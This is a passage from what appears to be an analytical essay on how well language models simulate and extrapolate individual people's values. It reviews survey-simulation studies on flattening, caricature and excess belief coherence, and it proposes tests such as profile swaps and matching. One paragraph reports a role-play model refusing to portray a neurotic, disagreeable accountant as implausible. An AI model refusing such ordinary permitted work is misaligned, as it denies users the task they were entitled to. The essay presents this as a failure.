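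The 79.5% is a useful benchmark but not a strict ceiling, because a simulation could in principle agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves. Suppose Ana answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time, the same pattern that Peng and colleagues had found. When the interview and surveys were added, the simulations agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). They also agreed with the person more often than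 a prediction based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party did, but by just 3.6 percentage points, so they relied less on the group but still relied on it to some extent.

The richer profiles also made accuracy more even across political groups and levels of education. The gap between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, no larger than the gap in how consistently people in those groups repeated their answers when asked again. The gap between levels of education shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap between levels of religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

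Removing 80% of the interview at random lowered agreement only from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. Turning the whole interview into bullet points lowered agreement to 68.7%. These results are encouraging for anyone who can't interview people for two hours, but average agreement is not very sensitive to the loss of a rare detail. If Ana mentioned only once that she had delivered a letter for a dead patient, a random cut of 80% would probably remove that detail, with little effect on her simulation's score over 150 questions about politics, religion and work.

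Some of the success came from answers that participants had more or less given already. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, somebody who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Drawing such inferences takes skill, but not much insight into anyone's values.

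Some caution is also warranted because the researchers did not include the combined profile or the comparison with the generic simulation in their original registered plan. Five of them also now have stakes in companies that simulate people, although the data collection and first analyses predate the companies. Other academics can request the survey responses and the simulations' answers, but not the interviews.

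### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1, so a better model may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. When Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts, its answers were also closer to its generic answers than to the person's. They were closer to the person's only when it had more information about each participant.

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use different measures. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but it calculated them across the questions each participant answered. In the invented example, this method gives a high correlation simply because Ana and Ben both condemn cruelty. The choice of measure doesn't explain the newer results, however, because knowledge about the average person could not alone raise agreement from 59.3% to 72.8%.

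The most convincing explanation is how closely the profile relates to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted some of a person's answers to the General Social Survey from their other answers to the same survey, and from an interview on similar topics. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to news headlines and hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. The results within each study also fit this explanation. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the model recovered far more about people's policy views than about their answers to unrelated questions.

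Park and colleagues' simulations also failed in economic games, which tested choices rather than attitudes. Participants chose how much money to share, contribute or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographic facts, 0.29 for those given interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. Using people's survey answers and two-hour interviews about their lives therefore did not improve predictions of how they would treat a stranger when money was at stake.

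Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested the effect of relevance more directly by varying the information given to four models that predicted answers to a personality questionnaire. A profile limited to personality-related material did nearly as well as the full profile, and occasionally better, while demographic facts alone did worse. When they tested several newer, more capable models on 17 decision tasks from the survey behind Peng and colleagues' profiles, accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations across people were still below 0.30.

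Questions about wills and promises to the dead are probably less related to what a typical profile contains than General Social Survey items are. Ana's profile would help most if it included something like the letter. Without that, even a model that predicts her politics and religion well may have to rely mostly on its prior. Predicting what she would think on reflection is a further step, which none of these studies tested.

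### What the spread of answers can show

Peng and colleagues suggest measuring progress partly by whether simulations vary as much as people do. This can help detect a model that gives everyone its default, since its answers will have almost no spread. But a good predictor with limited information should also vary less than people do, because it should keep estimates from weak evidence near the prior, as the shrinkage formula does.

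Let y be people's answers to a question and ŷ the predictions. A predictor is calibrated if the people for whom it predicts 60 give answers that average 60, and the same holds for every other value. Its errors, y − ŷ, then have no correlation with its predictions, so the covariance of y and ŷ equals the variance of ŷ. Dividing by both standard deviations (SD) gives the correlation:

r = cov(y, ŷ) / [SD(y) × SD(ŷ)] = SD(ŷ) / SD(y)

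A calibrated predictor whose correlation with people's answers is r therefore has r times the human spread. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4.1 had an average correlation of 0.23 with the participants, so calibrated predictions would have had 0.23 times their spread. The typical observed ratio was 0.63, nearly three times as much. (This rough calculation combines averages from Peng and colleagues with a median from Ahn and colleagues, and neither paper reports the result.) If the simulations of two people were 10 points apart, the people would be only about 3.7 points apart on average.

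On these figures, the simulations varied too much for what the model knew, even though they varied less than people. The cost shows up in the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predictions and answers. If the predictions have the right average and s is their spread relative to people's, this error is 1 + s² − 2rs times the error from giving everyone the human average. With r at 0.23:

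| Spread relative to people's | Error relative to giving everyone the human average |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 |
| 0.23 (calibrated) | 0.95 |
| 0.63 (observed) | 1.11 |
| 1 (as varied as people) | 1.54 |

This helps explain how the human average could beat a model whose predictions carried some information about each person. The predictions differed from the average by more than that information justified, and often in the wrong direction. Pushing them further apart would have made them worse. Similarly, Zhang and Ma found that adjusting simulated answers to match the distribution of human ones consistently lowered the correlations with individuals.

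The calculation doesn't rule out that the model is relying on its default. Its predictions can centre on the wrong value and still vary too much, and a model that made better use of the profile would have a higher r and ought to vary more. In Park and colleagues' study, the combined profile raised the spread from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human figure, which is encouraging because agreement with the participants also rose.

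A simulation of a population should reproduce people's unpredictable variation, so its answers should differ as much as theirs do. When predicting one person's answers, that extra variation only adds error. In a political survey, one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, GPT-3's predictions had 0.99 times the human spread, but predicting the human average for everyone was still more accurate.

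## Which commitments are lost

A simulation can score well on average and still lose the views that distinguish someone from other people. Flattening loses them by moving everyone's answers towards the model's default, so Ana's and Ben's answers become more alike. Caricature loses them by making everyone's answers more typical of their group, so Ana's and Ben's may end up further apart than they really are.

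A flattened Ana has mild reservations about abortion and the death penalty, tries to eat less meat, and would honour a dead man's wishes where practical. A caricatured Ana is a conservative Catholic who opposes abortion, supports the death penalty, gives up meat for Lent, and would ask her priest about the will. The caricature shares Ana's view on abortion, so it may seem more faithful to her. But neither version shares her belief that a promise to the dead is as binding as a promise to the living.

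### Stronger groups, weaker individuals

Researchers can look for caricature by measuring how much of the variation in answers is explained by group membership. This share is η² = B / (B + W), where B is the variance between groups and W is the variance within them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated η² for two Claude models and two Llama models. The models answered questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey on behalf of real respondents, given only their demographics and, for the General Social Survey, their political views and party. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in respondents' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

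Those are among the most extreme cases. The median excess on the American survey was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. A model can also raise the share without pushing the groups apart, by reducing the differences between people in the same group. If B is 10 and W is 90, the share is 10%. If a model leaves B at 10 but cuts W to 5, the share rises to 67%. Chen and colleagues found that the gaps between groups also grew two- to fourfold, so lost variation within groups wasn't the only cause.

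In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) give separate figures for the two changes. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared each simulated respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participant's. The table shows the variance of the answers, scaled so that the total for the real participants is 1.

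| Who answered | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

(The last two figures for each model are approximate because they combine published averages.) Gemini's answers varied nearly as much overall as people's, but they lacked about two-thirds of the variation that the profile doesn't explain, which is where an idiosyncratic commitment would show up. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer expected from someone with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

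Some of the missing variation is noise. But even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that as much as half the variance in people's answers was noise, profiles still explained more of the variance in the models' answers than in people's. Running the models repeatedly didn't make up for the missing variation either, because the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the profile left unexplained.

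### Beliefs that fit together too well

Ana opposes both abortion and the death penalty, a combination that is hard to place on a line from liberal to conservative. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared constraint in 28 models with constraint among respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitudes. It measured how much of the variation fell along a single main dimension and how strongly all the answers depended on one another.

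The simulated people's beliefs were much more constrained than real people's, and demographic traits accounted for far more of that constraint. The models also overemphasised the main dimension and lacked some of people's secondary patterns. Views like Ana's probably depend on those patterns.

The problem persists in recent models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme results, and its simulated members of each party varied less than half as much as real members.

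The format may explain part of this. GPT-6.1 Sol gave all of a person's answers in one reply, so its earlier answers could influence the later ones. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that synthetic correlations were stronger than real ones in 98.2% of comparisons. For Claude Opus 5, the median correlation between opinions was 0.476, against 0.127 in people. But the two open models that Bang and colleagues tested answered one question at a time and still had excess correlations, so a shared reply can't be the whole explanation.

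Making the answers more random doesn't solve the problem. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and adding life stories. These changes weakened the correlations, but mostly by making simulated people less consistent over repeated questioning. People simulated by one model, Qwen, switched sides 15% to 18% of the time when asked the same question twice, compared with 8% for real people asked ten days apart. Giving each simulated person lasting departures from their party's line worked better. But the researchers drew these departures at random, so the method can produce a realistic public overall while giving individual members the wrong departures.

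### When a model flattens and when it caricatures

The same model can make both errors. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models, most of them fairly small, the profiles of 1,144 invented people with up to 26 attributes each. They looked for "persona collapse", in which many profiles produce only a few kinds of behaviour. When Qwen3-32B simulated these people on a personality questionnaire, those assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, far more than the 2 that psychologists already regard as huge.

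When the same simulated people judged 131 moral dilemmas, Qwen3-32B effectively used only 1.8 of the five possible answers. The models mostly ignored differences between people, including political ones, since political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral judgements. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave the same answer for all 1,144 people on 17 of the dilemmas.

Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, and they instructed the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer". People might also agree more if they tried to be impartial. But extrapolation raises the same concern, because a model could easily interpret a request for Ana's considered view as a request for an impartial one.

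Which error occurs may depend on whether the profile contains an obvious clue. Suchecki and Florès found that the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential one dominated instead on 13 of the 15 questions. The model would therefore tend to draw on Ana's Catholicism when answering a question about abortion, and hiding her religion might only make it rely more on another attribute.

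Without a good clue, a model may fall back on a more generic answer. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated older Europeans' attitudes to retirement and financial risk. Simulations based on seven demographic facts gave answers too close to the population average. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers produced more varied responses, but still too few extreme ones. On this account, a model would have Ana answer like a typical Catholic about abortion and like a typical advice-giver about a family grave.

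### Combinations a model finds implausible

Sometimes a model refuses outright to play an unusual person. Xiao and colleagues report that HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, refused to introduce itself as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because such a person might not suit "a stable accounting career". It also objected that the accountant had no education, which is a more reasonable complaint. The researchers had deliberately kept unusual but possible combinations like this one. This is only one example. When a model refuses, the user at least knows something is wrong, whereas nobody might have noticed if it had quietly made the accountant more agreeable.

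Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, study views that a person really holds but that are unlikely given their background. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the electricity grid's reliability. They argue that models tend to merge such conflicting views into one consistent position. A prompted model returns to its general expectations over a long conversation, and fine-tuning averages out unusual views. Their argument is plausible, but their most direct illustration is one case study of an affluent liberal.

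The proposed method, QuirkyMind, represents a person by the full text of their background and a compact summary of its meaning. Training alternates between two steps. The first moves the model's internal representation of the person towards their real answer and away from the other options. The second teaches the model to put that answer into words. Averaged across seven survey topics, the accuracy of three small models rose from 27–29% to 38–41%.

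Those averages combine typical and unusual views, so they don't show how many unusual ones were preserved. On questions about religion, the Llama model's accuracy fell slightly, from 19.2% to 18.5%. In a separate test on everyday dialogue, QuirkyMind scored 0.862 on a measure of exaggerated stereotypes, compared with 0.725 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method seems to make better use of people's backgrounds, but it may not prevent caricatures of someone like Ana.

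### Why reflection could make the loss worse

To extrapolate Ana's views rather than just simulate them, a model has to predict which ones she would change, and contradictions among them are a natural place to look for mistakes. But an idiosyncratic commitment can easily look like a contradiction, since by definition her other views don't predict it. Models that already overestimate how neatly people's beliefs fit together will be especially likely to mistake such a commitment for a contradiction.

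Suppose nine of Ana's recorded views fit the principle that she should relieve suffering where she can, but her view of promises to the dead does not. Changing one view is simpler than changing nine, so a model that makes the smallest revision will drop her view of promises. If it does this for each view that doesn't fit, the remaining views will be ones it could have predicted from each other.

This reasoning is wrong because a commitment can be unexpected without being inconsistent with a person's other beliefs. Ana can believe both that suffering matters and that promises to the dead are binding. These values conflict over the family grave, but nearly everyone has some values that conflict. She could resolve the conflict by keeping the promise and paying for some bed nets herself.

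*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that models overstate agreement among reflective people. The study used seven models to simulate 277 professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field very similar views. Since philosophers examine their beliefs as part of their work, models that overstate agreement among them might well do the same for other people who reflect on their values.

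*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science with simulated counterparts. The simulations matched each group's average views closely but matched individuals less well. They were also more coherent than the people. The paper suggests, as a provocation, that machines are better philosophers if coherence is the measure. Coherence would be a bad measure for extrapolating a person's values, because a perfectly coherent set of views may be one the person would never accept.

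Both studies simulated views that people already held, so neither tests whether a reflection step removes further commitments. Philosophers might also agree more if they reflected for longer or made fewer mistakes. But their disagreement should make us doubt that an answer is more reflective just because it is tidier.

### When dropping a commitment is right

Some unusual commitments rest on mistakes. Suppose Ana eats no meat only because she once read that her church forbids it. She would probably eat meat again if she learned that it doesn't, and a good extrapolation should reflect that. So the loss of a commitment isn't enough to show that the model has substituted its own defaults for the person's values.

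The final verdict can also be misleading in the other direction. Ana believes that promises to the dead are *as* binding as promises to the living. If she would break a promise to a living friend to save a child, this belief gives her a reason to override the will and buy the nets, and she could do so without giving up anything unusual about her view. A model could also tell her to uphold the will because people should generally obey the law. She might prefer that answer, but the reasoning would ignore her actual commitment.

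The reason for the change is more revealing. "Your church doesn't forbid meat" corrects a belief that Ana's commitment depends on. "You would break the same promise to a living friend" appeals to something she already accepts. "Most thoughtful people come to see that welfare matters more" appeals to what other people think, and would persuade her only if she trusted their judgement on this question. "This sits uneasily with your compassion" sounds more personal, but it assumes without argument that her compassion should outweigh her commitment.

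Ana's agreement is better evidence if she gives it before she sees the conclusion, since the model might otherwise talk her into agreeing. She could say in advance that she would eat meat if her church allowed it, but that no number of lives saved would release her from a promise. These statements wouldn't settle the matter, because people can be wrong about what would change their minds, but they would provide a check on the model's conclusion.

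A model can also offer an acceptable reason that had no effect on its answer. A researcher could check for this by changing the relevant fact and asking again. If the profile now says that Ana's church does forbid meat, and the model still predicts that she will start eating it, the correction didn't drive the prediction. The researcher could also check whether the model examines common beliefs as strictly as rare ones. If Ana has to justify her view of promises but not her view that suffering is bad, the model may be testing her beliefs for familiarity rather than error.

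If someone would accept no reason to give up a cruel view, even after long reflection, an accurate extrapolation should report that they would keep it. One objection is that this standard protects prejudice, but a model can still refuse to act on the view, or argue against it openly, without pretending that the person would have come to disagree with it.

### Minority moral traditions

A commitment may seem idiosyncratic only because it comes from a tradition that the model seldom uses. Suppose a third person, Minh, grew up tending his ancestors' graves and believes that the living have duties to the dead. He might agree with Ana about the will, but his view isn't idiosyncratic, because one could predict it from his other beliefs and his community. A model can learn about his tradition from books and from its other members, whereas Ana's belief about promises may appear only in her own record.

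Minh and Ana therefore need different help. Naming Minh's tradition could supply reasons that the model would otherwise overlook, while calling Ana a Catholic tells it little about her view of promises. But naming Minh's tradition could also lead the model to caricature him, and it might make every answer about his ancestors. *A Tale of Two Identities* compares 1,512 personas written by three models with descriptions written by people, and finds that the models disproportionately emphasized racial markers.

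Models may leave religion out altogether if nobody mentions a tradition. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and the typical rating was "maybe".

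The 8% figure probably makes the neglect look worse than it is, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept those with the largest gaps between people's expectations and the models' answers. The scoring may also have missed some mentions. One answer about coping with a year of mistakes scored zero even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". The questions came without a user profile, so the study describes the models' defaults, not how they would answer a user described as devout. Those defaults still matter when a model selects the arguments a person will consider, because models draw on a narrower range of values than people do.

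Evidence on non-Western values is less direct. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a simple table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. When the models gave a single answer to each question, they were at most 9 percentage points less accurate than the table on the American survey, but 14 to 22 points less accurate on the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The international survey includes Western countries and asks different questions, so culture may not explain the whole difference. In Park and colleagues' study, richer profiles slightly widened the gap between people with different levels of religious attendance, so adding detail may not remove such gaps.

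*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models relied disproportionately on Abrahamic traditions when they answered moral dilemmas. In one of those studies, models simulated debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews, and the Christian side won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. If a model simulated Minh's reflection as this kind of debate, it might drop his duty to the dead because of a Christian argument that neither he nor Ana would accept.

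## Tests that compare extrapolations of contrasting people

A single extrapolation rarely reveals that a model has substituted its own moral defaults, but comparing extrapolations for people who disagree can. If the model reaches nearly the same conclusion about the family grave for Ana, for Ben and for an empty profile, then Ana's and Ben's profiles had little effect on its answer.

The model's answers are enough to test whether a profile has an effect, but testing whether they are right requires something to compare them with. Researchers could use a person's views after a shorter period of reflection. They could record Ana's views, give her a month to read the arguments and discuss them with people she trusts, and then ask her again. The model would see only the record from before that month.

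### How much of a contrast the model recovers

The numbers in this example are invented. After real deliberation, Ana rates her support for overriding the will and buying the nets at 20 out of 100. Ben, who has decided that the dead own nothing, rates his at 80. The model predicts 48 for Ana and 58 for Ben, and gives 55 with an empty profile. It recovers this share of their disagreement:

contrast recovered = (prediction for Ben − prediction for Ana) / (Ben's answer − Ana's answer) = (58 − 48) / (80 − 20) = 10/60, or 17%

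Other predictions would give different results:

| Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben | Contrast recovered | Average error | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 0% | 30 | The default for both |
| 48 | 58 | 17% | 25 | Flattened |
| 5 | 95 | 150% | 15 | Caricature |
| 35 | 95 | 100% | 15 | Right contrast, but both too high |
| 80 | 20 | −100% | 60 | Reversed |

The caricature has a smaller average error than the flattened predictions, so a researcher who looked only at error would prefer it and might not notice the exaggeration. A researcher who looked only at the contrast would miss that 35 and 95 are both 15 points too high, so it makes sense to report both measures.

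Recovering 17% doesn't prove substitution, because sound shrinkage with a weight w of 0.17 would have the same effect. A straight line through the two predictions would match people's real answers at 53.6, close to the model's default of 55. That would suggest substitution if people who deliberate about this question average 40, but not if they average 54.

Comparing only two people can't settle this, but with a larger sample, the projection regression used for medical surrogates can separate the influence of the model's default from that of the human average.

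The people in each pair need to disagree substantially. If Ana and Ben had ended at 48 and 52, small errors would have changed the ratio enormously. A sample of typical people could also make a model look better than it is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that predictions for more distinctive people often drift back towards average answers.

### Removing the profile

For the empty-profile comparison, a researcher deletes everything about the person from the prompt, keeps the instructions, question and layout, and compares the answers with and without the profile. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, even kept the markers around where the user's history would go, so that only the content changed. In the invented example, Ana's profile moved the answer 7 points from the default and Ben's moved it 3. If repeated runs of the same prompt typically differ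 by more than 7 points, neither profile has made a detectable difference.

If the model's answer clearly changes with the profile, something in the profile affected it, but the change doesn't show what. Any long text about a religious person might have moved the answer just as far. The answer could also move in the wrong direction, which is why Park and colleagues checked whether simulations were closer to the person or to a generic simulation. If the answer doesn't change, it may still be correct, since some people do hold the view that the model gives by default.

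The comparison becomes harder when the model works in several steps. *ANIMASK* (2026) studies characters that language models play in simulated stories, each with a card describing a persona. It replays their decisions without the card, but the story up to that point was written with the card in place, so some of its influence remains. The paper therefore calculates limits on how often the card changed what a character did. "Adherence", α, is the share of decisions that fit the card. "Efficacy", η, is the share that fit the card and also come out differently in the replay. The true share lies between them:

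η ≤ share of decisions that the card changed ≤ α

Suppose that 70 of 100 decisions fit the card and 20 of those 70 change without it. The card then made a difference to between 20% and 70% of the 100 decisions. The upper limit holds if any decision the card changes ends up fitting the card. The lower limit holds if reusing the story can hide the card's effect but can't create a false one.

The gap between 20% and 70% is a reason not to judge an extrapolation by how well it fits the profile. Most of Ana's predicted views might fit her record because nearly everyone holds them. To measure the full effect of her profile, the researcher should remove it from the start. If it were removed only before the verdict, it would already have influenced the model's summary and choice of arguments.

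### Swapping and scrambling profiles

In a profile swap, the model receives Ben's profile instead of Ana's while everything else stays the same. Its answer should move from Ana's view towards Ben's. Ahn and colleagues used a related test in which they reassigned finished predictions to other participants. This takes less compute because the model doesn't have to produce new answers.

A model can easily pass a swap test between people as different as Ana and Ben, since it only has to detect that one is devout and the other isn't. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested replacements that varied in how similar they were to the original person. Its task is unusually close to extrapolation, because the model has to predict which argument will change a particular person's mind. The data came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed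 it. For each of 133 posts by 41 people, a model had to pick a reply that had changed the poster's mind from among replies that hadn't.

The researchers started with 327 posts and removed those that two models could often get right without knowing anything about the poster. This is a sensible way to find questions that require personal information, but it also makes models without that information score lower than they would on a random selection. Without personalisation, Llama-3.1-8B put a successful reply in its top three for 36.8% of the posts. This rose to 45.8% after it learned from the poster's history with the PRIME method.

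Zhang and colleagues then replaced each poster's learned preferences and written summary with someone else's. Every replacement lowered accuracy in both models they tested. The drop was largest when the information came from the most similar person and smaller when it came from someone very different. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who write similar posts may still find different replies convincing, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences. With a very different person's information, the model may ignore the irrelevant preferences and rely on general knowledge.

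This explanation is plausible, but the sample is small. The researchers also measured similarity from the text of people's posts, which may reflect their favourite topics more than their values. Still, the result is a good reason to include similar people in a swap test. For Ana, the most informative replacement might be another Catholic nurse who thinks promises lapse at death. Even with a very different person's information, PRIME beat the model with no personalisation, so some of its advantage apparently came from learning to reason about the task rather than from information about the poster.

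*Less Is Personal* separates these two kinds of benefit more directly. Liu and colleagues used tasks such as tagging films, rating products and writing headlines, in which a model sees some of a user's past behaviour and predicts what the user did next. They replaced the user's records with other users' records that matched in task, subject, length, relevance to the question and, where possible, date, but they did not match on what the other users had done. They then measured how much each set of records raised the log-probability per token (a piece of text about the size of a word) of the user's real output, compared with an empty profile.

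| Records given to the model | Gain over an empty profile | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 59% |
| Records with the actions shuffled | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 12% |

More than half of the gain therefore remained when the records came from suitable strangers. The records probably helped as worked examples of the task, regardless of who wrote them. Comparing the user's own profile only with an empty one would have made the whole gain look like an effect of personal information.

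Content matching can exclude idiosyncratic commitments. Liu and colleagues found enough matches for 87.5% of the records and left out the rest. Records with no counterpart are likely to include some of the most unusual ones. If nobody else in the sample had carried a letter for a dead patient, the test would drop the part of Ana's record that best distinguishes her.

Scrambling a profile, for example by shuffling the actions in the table above, keeps its general appearance but breaks its connection to the person. For Ana, shuffling might pair the dying patient's request with the decision to post the letter. If the model's answer about the will stays the same, the model was probably responding to the subject of the story rather than to what she did.

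*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a scrambled profile to test a model that judges chatbot replies on behalf of users. The profiles covered seven characteristics, including age, region, education and how often the user gives feedback. When the judge had no information about the user, it preferred replies written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's true profile, this fell to 54.8%. With a scrambled profile, about 3.3 points of that 7.7-point shift remained, so 57% of the shift depended on having the right profile.

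The average also obscured a difference between users. Having the right profile accounted for 66% of the effect for users classed as expressive in their feedback, but only 34% for users who gave no feedback. Averaging the results of an extrapolation test could easily obscure the same problem if the model follows the profiles of people who explain their values at length but ignores the profiles of people who show their values mostly through their actions.

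All these comparisons require profiles in the same format and of similar length. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the way a prompt indicated someone's race affected the answers more than which race it indicated. Answers for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while answers for one group correlated at about 0.66 across different types of cue. If Ana's profile were an interview and Ben's were a questionnaire, a difference between their extrapolations might come from the format.

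### Matching extrapolations to people

A matching test checks whether an extrapolation contains enough of the person for somebody else to recognise them. A researcher removes the names from 20 people's extrapolations, shuffles the extrapolations and gives them to a judge along with the 20 profiles. The judge assigns one extrapolation to each person. A judge who guessed would get one match right on average, or 5%, and would get four or more right only about 2% of the time.

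Beating chance may require little knowledge of individuals. Suppose the 20 people fall into five groups of four with similar backgrounds. A judge who can recognise only each person's group, and guesses within it, will get five right on average, or 25%. That is five times the chance rate, but extrapolations based only on group stereotypes could produce it.

People can also be identified by their wording. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) describes an automated matching test with 44 messages from a simulated discussion among five personas, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A program that compared the messages' text with each profile correctly matched eight of the nine messages from a persona called the Degen Trader, but only three of nine from the Existentialist. Such a program could correctly match a persona with a distinctive vocabulary whatever conclusions its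 messages reached.

An extrapolation that mentions Ana's faith and her dying patients before recommending the usual compromise would be easy to match to her, even though its conclusion is the default one. The researcher should therefore rewrite all the extrapolations in one plain style and remove jobs, religions and anecdotes, leaving the conclusion and the reasons that support it. Decoys can check whether this worked. Each decoy combines the default conclusion with details from one person's profile, then goes through the same rewriting. If judges can match the decoys as well as the real extrapolations, the test is measuring those personal details.

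How well the judges know the person also matters. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges chose among a real person's answers and several simulated versions. Five strangers picked some simulated answers at least as often as the real ones, but seven acquaintances picked the real ones most. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that a reply can seem human without seeming like a particular human. *Who are you?* (2026) compares how convincingly a machine and a person's friends imitate that person. This comparison is useful because, if Ana's friends can't write an extrapolation that judges match to her, her profile may contain too little for anyone to succeed.

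Even a perfect matching score wouldn't show that the extrapolations were right. If the model consistently exaggerated each person's views, judges would find it especially easy to match the extrapolations to the people.

### Pairs that separate groups from commitments

Comparing a model's extrapolations for two people can show whether it is using their commitments or just their background. One such test pairs people who have similar demographics but disagree on a commitment. Suppose Clara is a Catholic hospice nurse of Ana's age who, unlike Ana, believes promises lapse at death. If the model reaches the same conclusion about the will for both, it has probably relied on what they have in common.

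The reverse pair differs in demographics but shares a commitment. Ana and Minh, who tends his ancestors' graves, might both want to uphold the will. The model should then reach similar conclusions for them, though perhaps for different reasons. A model that relied on demographics would get both pairs wrong by treating Ana like Clara and unlike Minh. A model that gave everyone its default would treat all three alike. It would fail with Ana and Clara but could appear to pass with Ana and Minh, so a study needs both kinds of pair.

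*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) sets out to test the related hypothesis that demographic profiles bring a model closer to a group's average answers by making its answers for the group's members too similar. If this is right, a model could match a national survey's averages more closely while becoming worse at telling Ana from Clara, so researchers should report results for the pairs separately from any group average.

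When a profile states someone's values clearly, demographics may add almost nothing. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulated survey respondents using written accounts of their values, and removing their demographic details lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. Inferring the demographics from the values was much less accurate, at 39.5% to 59.2% depending on the country. These results are encouraging, but the written accounts stated the relevant values directly, while with Ana's record the model mostly has to infer a value from what she did.

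*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish what a person values from features that happen to accompany it. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might learn that the patient values explanations or that the patient likes family doctors. Asking the assistant to choose for the patient between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't would show which it had learned.

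The benchmark contains such coincidences by design. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers an option that combines one moral value with one superficial feature, such as formal language. It then predicts the user's choice between an option with only the value and one with only the feature. Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, the models predicted the option with the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised this to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Showing them more examples made almost no difference.

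The results varied by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time, but fidelity was among the values they followed least. In W. D. Ross's moral philosophy, fidelity includes the duty to keep promises. This is a bad sign for Ana, although these models are now old.

A score of 30% doesn't necessarily mean the models were wrong. The examples support the value and the superficial feature equally well, so a user who always chose formal language may have wanted formal language itself. Human participants predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. Models were also accurate when told which values the options expressed. The models seem to have trouble inferring a value from choices, and it isn't clear how well people would do at the same task.

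The design is easy to adapt. Suppose every promise in Ana's record was to a fellow Catholic. A researcher could ask the model what she would do about a promise to a dead atheist, and about a dead Catholic's wish that she never promised to carry out. If she would honour the promise but not the wish, a model that extrapolates her values correctly should predict both choices. If nothing in her record shows whether the promise or the shared faith matters to her, the best answer would describe both possibilities and identify the question that would decide between them.

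### Editing one commitment

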